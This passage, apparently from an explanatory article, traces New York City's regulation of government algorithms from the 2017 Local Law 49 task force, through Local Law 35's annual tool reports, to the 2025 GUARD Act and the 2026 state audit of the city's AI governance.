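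The shadow report proposes that agencies log every change to a system's code or model, explain plainly why they made it, and tell the public how long they will keep these records. It also proposes giving outside researchers access to archived data. To show why this matters, Richardson cites the police department's stop-and-frisk records, which showed that officers had unlawfully targeted Black and Latino New Yorkers. Legal organizations obtained those records only through a lawsuit. Like the task force, the coalition did not estimate what archiving would cost.

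### Consensus and general wording

The task force explained why its recommendations were so general. It included only what its members could agree on, which sometimes meant choosing a broad recommendation over a more specific one. Some members also worried that too much detail would suggest more certainty than they had, and the task force wanted advice that would still apply as technology changed.

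Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argued in The Verge's *NYC's algorithm task force was 'a waste,' member says* (2019) that the report was so broad that the city could have produced it without the task force. She also said that it reflected the city's view and left out much of the members' dissent. The mayor had created an algorithms officer on the day he released the report, but Whittaker said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses* (2019) that the office the report proposed would have very little authority. Laura Feyer, a City Hall spokeswoman, replied that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations".

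Whittaker's complaint about dissent is partly right. The report describes several disagreements, but it does not identify who or how many members held each view, and it includes no minority recommendations. The law did not require consensus. The task force could have set out the competing proposals on enforcement or disclosure and recorded the support for each, which would have given the Council something more definite to work with.

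Her main criticism is stronger, because the law asked for procedures on explanations, testing and redress, and the task force mostly recommended that a future body develop them. The shortage of real systems to examine may explain some of this, but not all. In June 2019 the AI Now Institute had asked for steps that agencies could take immediately, and suggested letting students challenge errors in the school match. The task force could have recommended this without agreeing on a definition or seeing any code, and the Department of Education's general counsel was a member. The final report contains no recommendation on school appeals.

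## National attention and the rules that followed

### The claim to be first

NYCLU's *City Council Passes First Bill in Nation to Address Transparency, Bias*, a press release from the day of the Council's vote, described the bill as the first in the country to seek oversight of government algorithms and examine how error and bias enter their design. Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017) also called it "the first measure of its kind in the country". Vacca told Government Technology that the whole nation would be watching.

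Some supporters expected other governments to copy the results. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Local Law 49* quotes the research institute Data & Society, which wrote in January 2018 that the task force's findings would "likely serve as a national or international model". The American Civil Liberties Union was planning a legislative agenda on the subject for all its state affiliates. Other cities had a practical reason to want a model. A study by Ellen Goodman, the Rutgers law professor, and Robert Brauneis had found that most cities disclosed nothing about their software because they feared repercussions from the companies that sold it. Goodman thought New York had the power to push back.

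The claim that Local Law 49 was first is true in the narrow sense that it was the first US law to set up a task force on a government's automated decision systems. Santa Clara County, California, in 2016 and Seattle in 2017 had already passed ordinances requiring officials to seek approval from elected representatives before acquiring surveillance technology. Those ordinances were binding on the agencies they covered, but they didn't apply to software for assigning school places or welfare benefits. Local Law 49 covered far more kinds of software but set no binding rules for how agencies used it. Rashida Richardson, then at the NYCLU, made the most defensible version of the claim in the press release, where she called the bill the first "to take such a broad view of the problem".

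Some early coverage also overstated what the law did. Government Technology wrote that the task force would "monitor the fairness and validity of algorithms", but the Council had asked it only for recommendations.

By late 2019 many people saw the law as a warning. Most of the harshest critics, such as Meredith Whittaker and Albert Fox Cahn, had taken part or campaigned for a stronger law, so they had reason to be disappointed. But reporters with no such stake were later almost as critical. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) concludes that the city's efforts up to then had fallen far short of "a coherent or enforceable framework".

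The skeptics of 2017 were partly right about what would go wrong. Goodman had worried that the task force would defer too much to companies' claims of trade secrecy, but its members complained mainly that the city itself would not tell them about its systems.

### Other governments

In 2019 New York State legislators proposed a state task force on automated decision systems. Washington State's House Bill 1655, introduced the same year, called for an inventory of the systems that public agencies used and binding rules for using them. In that respect it was closer to Vacca's original bill than to Local Law 49, but it did not pass.

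The New York State bill resembles Local Law 49 so closely that it was probably based on it, but the resemblance alone does not prove this. The evidence that the city influenced the Washington bill is weaker, because that bill's sponsors wanted the binding rules that New York City had left out. They also introduced it about ten months before the task force reported, so they could not have used the findings that Data & Society had expected to become a model.

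New York State has since begun its own inventory of AI use and has had similar trouble. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reported that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had publicly disclosed uses of AI that could directly affect the public. The low number raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous.

### The algorithms officer

Mayor de Blasio issued the city's first new rule, Executive Order 50, in November 2019, on the day he released the task force's report. The order created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. According to City & State, he created the post at the task force's suggestion, which makes this the clearest case of the report leading to action.

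The mayor created an officer position instead of the citywide body that the task force had proposed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's December 2019 summary, the officer would do much of the work proposed for that body, including explaining systems to the public and writing guidelines on how much agencies should disclose when people asked about them. The order acted on the task force's central proposal and addressed part of the 2018 question about explanations, but it did not give people a right to an explanation.

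A later mayor can undo an executive order without the Council. In January 2022, his first month in office, Mayor Eric Adams merged the city's technology offices into a new Office of Technology and Innovation. He abolished the post, which had lasted just over two years, and the new office took over the officer's responsibilities.

### The annual list of algorithmic tools

By then the Council had passed a law that agencies did have to follow. Peter Koo, who had questioned the task force's chairs in 2019, sponsored the bill, Int. 1806, and the Council approved it on December 15, 2021. De Blasio left office two weeks later, and neither he nor Adams signed the bill. The City Clerk certified that it was returned unsigned on January 14, 2022.

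*Local Law 35 of 2022* requires every New York City agency to report each "algorithmic tool" it used in the previous calendar year. The agency must give the tool's name and purpose, the type and source of its data, how staff use the results, any vendor's role and, if known, when the agency began using it. An office chosen by the mayor compiles the reports for the mayor and the Council speaker by March 31 each year. The law addresses the 2018 question about public information and restores much of the list that the Council had dropped from Vacca's bill. It does not cover explanations for individuals, tests for bias, redress or archiving.

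The Council defined an algorithmic tool more narrowly than it had defined an ADS. The tool must come from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or similar data analysis, and the decisions it supports must "materially impact" the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. The Council excluded calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets by name.

The exclusion lets agencies avoid the argument over spreadsheets that had occupied the task force. But a spreadsheet that adds up points for a welfare benefit seems to fall outside the law, however much depends on the total. On a strict reading, the high school match does too, because it follows a fixed procedure not derived from data. The Council could have avoided this by basing the exclusion on what a tool decides rather than on its type of software.

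Local Law 35 also has narrower exemptions, which favors disclosure. Local Law 49 explicitly protected proprietary information, while Local Law 35 lets agencies withhold only information whose disclosure would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The newer law poses little risk to vendors because it does not require disclosure of their code.

The latest annual report is the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), which covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools. The total was 31 for 2022, 46 for 2023 and 55 for 2024. The health department reported the most, with 17, followed by the Mayor's Office with 12. The police department reported three.

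The 56 percent rise in one year may reflect better reporting as well as greater use. Only two of the 86 tools came from an office new to the process, but agencies that had taken part before may have become more thorough. The list now includes everyday chatbots. According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), at least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions.

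One entry concerns a tool that the Administration for Children's Services began using in May 2018, the month the mayor announced the task force. Anyone can now read how the tool works. About ten days into an investigation, it estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. A review unit has time to check about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it chooses those with the highest estimates. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the estimates. The agency trained the current model on about 815,000 records of investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022.

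This is much more than the task force's members could learn from the city in their first year. But the entry gives no error rate and no comparison between racial groups, so a reader cannot judge whether the tool is accurate or fair. It also describes the data only vaguely, mentioning past investigations and time in foster care and stating that the model uses only the agency's own administrative records. City & State reported in 2025 that the tool's variables included neighborhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status. Both accounts could be true, since an agency's records can include an address, but a parent would not learn about these variables from the entry.

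### The GUARD Act

The annual public list included some tools but set no rules for how agencies used them. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli criticized this gap in an audit that covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the Department of Education. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), he found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework".

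In October 2023 the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. Two years later the Office of Technology and Innovation said it had "addressed" 35 of them, which left unclear how many were finished. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's Committee on Technology, dismissed the plan as "words on a page". A spokesman for the office replied that it had convened experts, published preliminary guidance and held public listening sessions.

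Gutiérrez had introduced Int. 199, a bill for a dedicated oversight office, in February 2024. citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024) records the administration's objections that October. Alex Foard, who testified for it, warned that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the risk assessments the city was developing and the staffing for the annual report. He also said the new office would take over some of the Commission on Human Rights' powers to investigate and enforce, which raised a fair question about who should handle discrimination complaints. His first objection is weaker in hindsight, because state auditors found in 2026 that the city was still developing its risk assessments.

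The Council passed the bill on November 25, 2025, by 48 votes to 0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). It approved two companion bills the same day and called the package the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. All three became law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025) lists them as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195.

Local Law 188, formerly Int. 199, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess a tool's risks before an agency deploys it, receive questions and complaints from the public, and correct problems that arise. This goes further than the advisory body that the task force's members could agree on, and it addresses the 2018 question about redress. The public can complain about any use of an algorithmic tool, not only one that the city has already found to be biased.

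Local Law 193 requires the AI oversight office to set basic standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI affecting the public. The standards are mandatory and will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, according to New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office, other AI initiatives* (2025). The law therefore addresses the question of disproportionate impact.

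Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. A tool already in use when the office opens, such as the one for child welfare investigations, may never appear on it. People will still need the annual report to find such a tool, and the Council intends to bring that report under the new office. The Council's summaries of the three laws do not mention archiving or a right to an explanation of one's own case.

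Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the Council in October 2025 that the bills did not specify what the standards should be or what an audit should check. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, was more concerned about whether City Hall would give the office real influence and whether the office could review tools quickly enough for agencies. Both concerns are reasonable. Standards written into the law would have been harder for a reluctant mayor to weaken, but also harder to update.

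Binding rules still have to be enforced, and the city has a poor record of enforcing a related law, Local Law 144, which regulates software that employers use in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 state audit found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in handling complaints. A different city department enforces that law, but the new office will also have to review compliance and handle complaints.

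The New York City Council has also continued to order studies. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which became law without the mayor's signature, calls for a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees. The report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

### The new office and the 2026 audit

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, and the city was supposed to create the Office of Algorithmic Accountability by that June. The budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed, and City Hall told the publication that work on it was moving ahead. By August 31 the city had announced nothing further, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

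DiNapoli's follow-up audit, published on August 27, found that as of April the city had only partly carried out each of his three 2023 recommendations. It had drafted definitions of AI, formed a steering committee and begun to develop risk assessments. But it still had no complete inventory of AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for public concerns. Agencies decided for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive also reported that the city had not set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, and that officials still disagreed about what counted as AI. The city's spokesman pointed to the record number of tools in the March report, but that answers only part of the criticism because a longer list can still be incomplete.

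Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, is one of the officials now advising City Hall on these questions. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) reported in March that she had become a senior adviser on technology to the deputy mayor for operations. Gutiérrez said in July that she was encouraged by her conversations with Richardson and Lisa Gelobter, the city's chief technology officer. City Hall declined to make either available for an interview and gave little detail about its progress in carrying out the GUARD Act.
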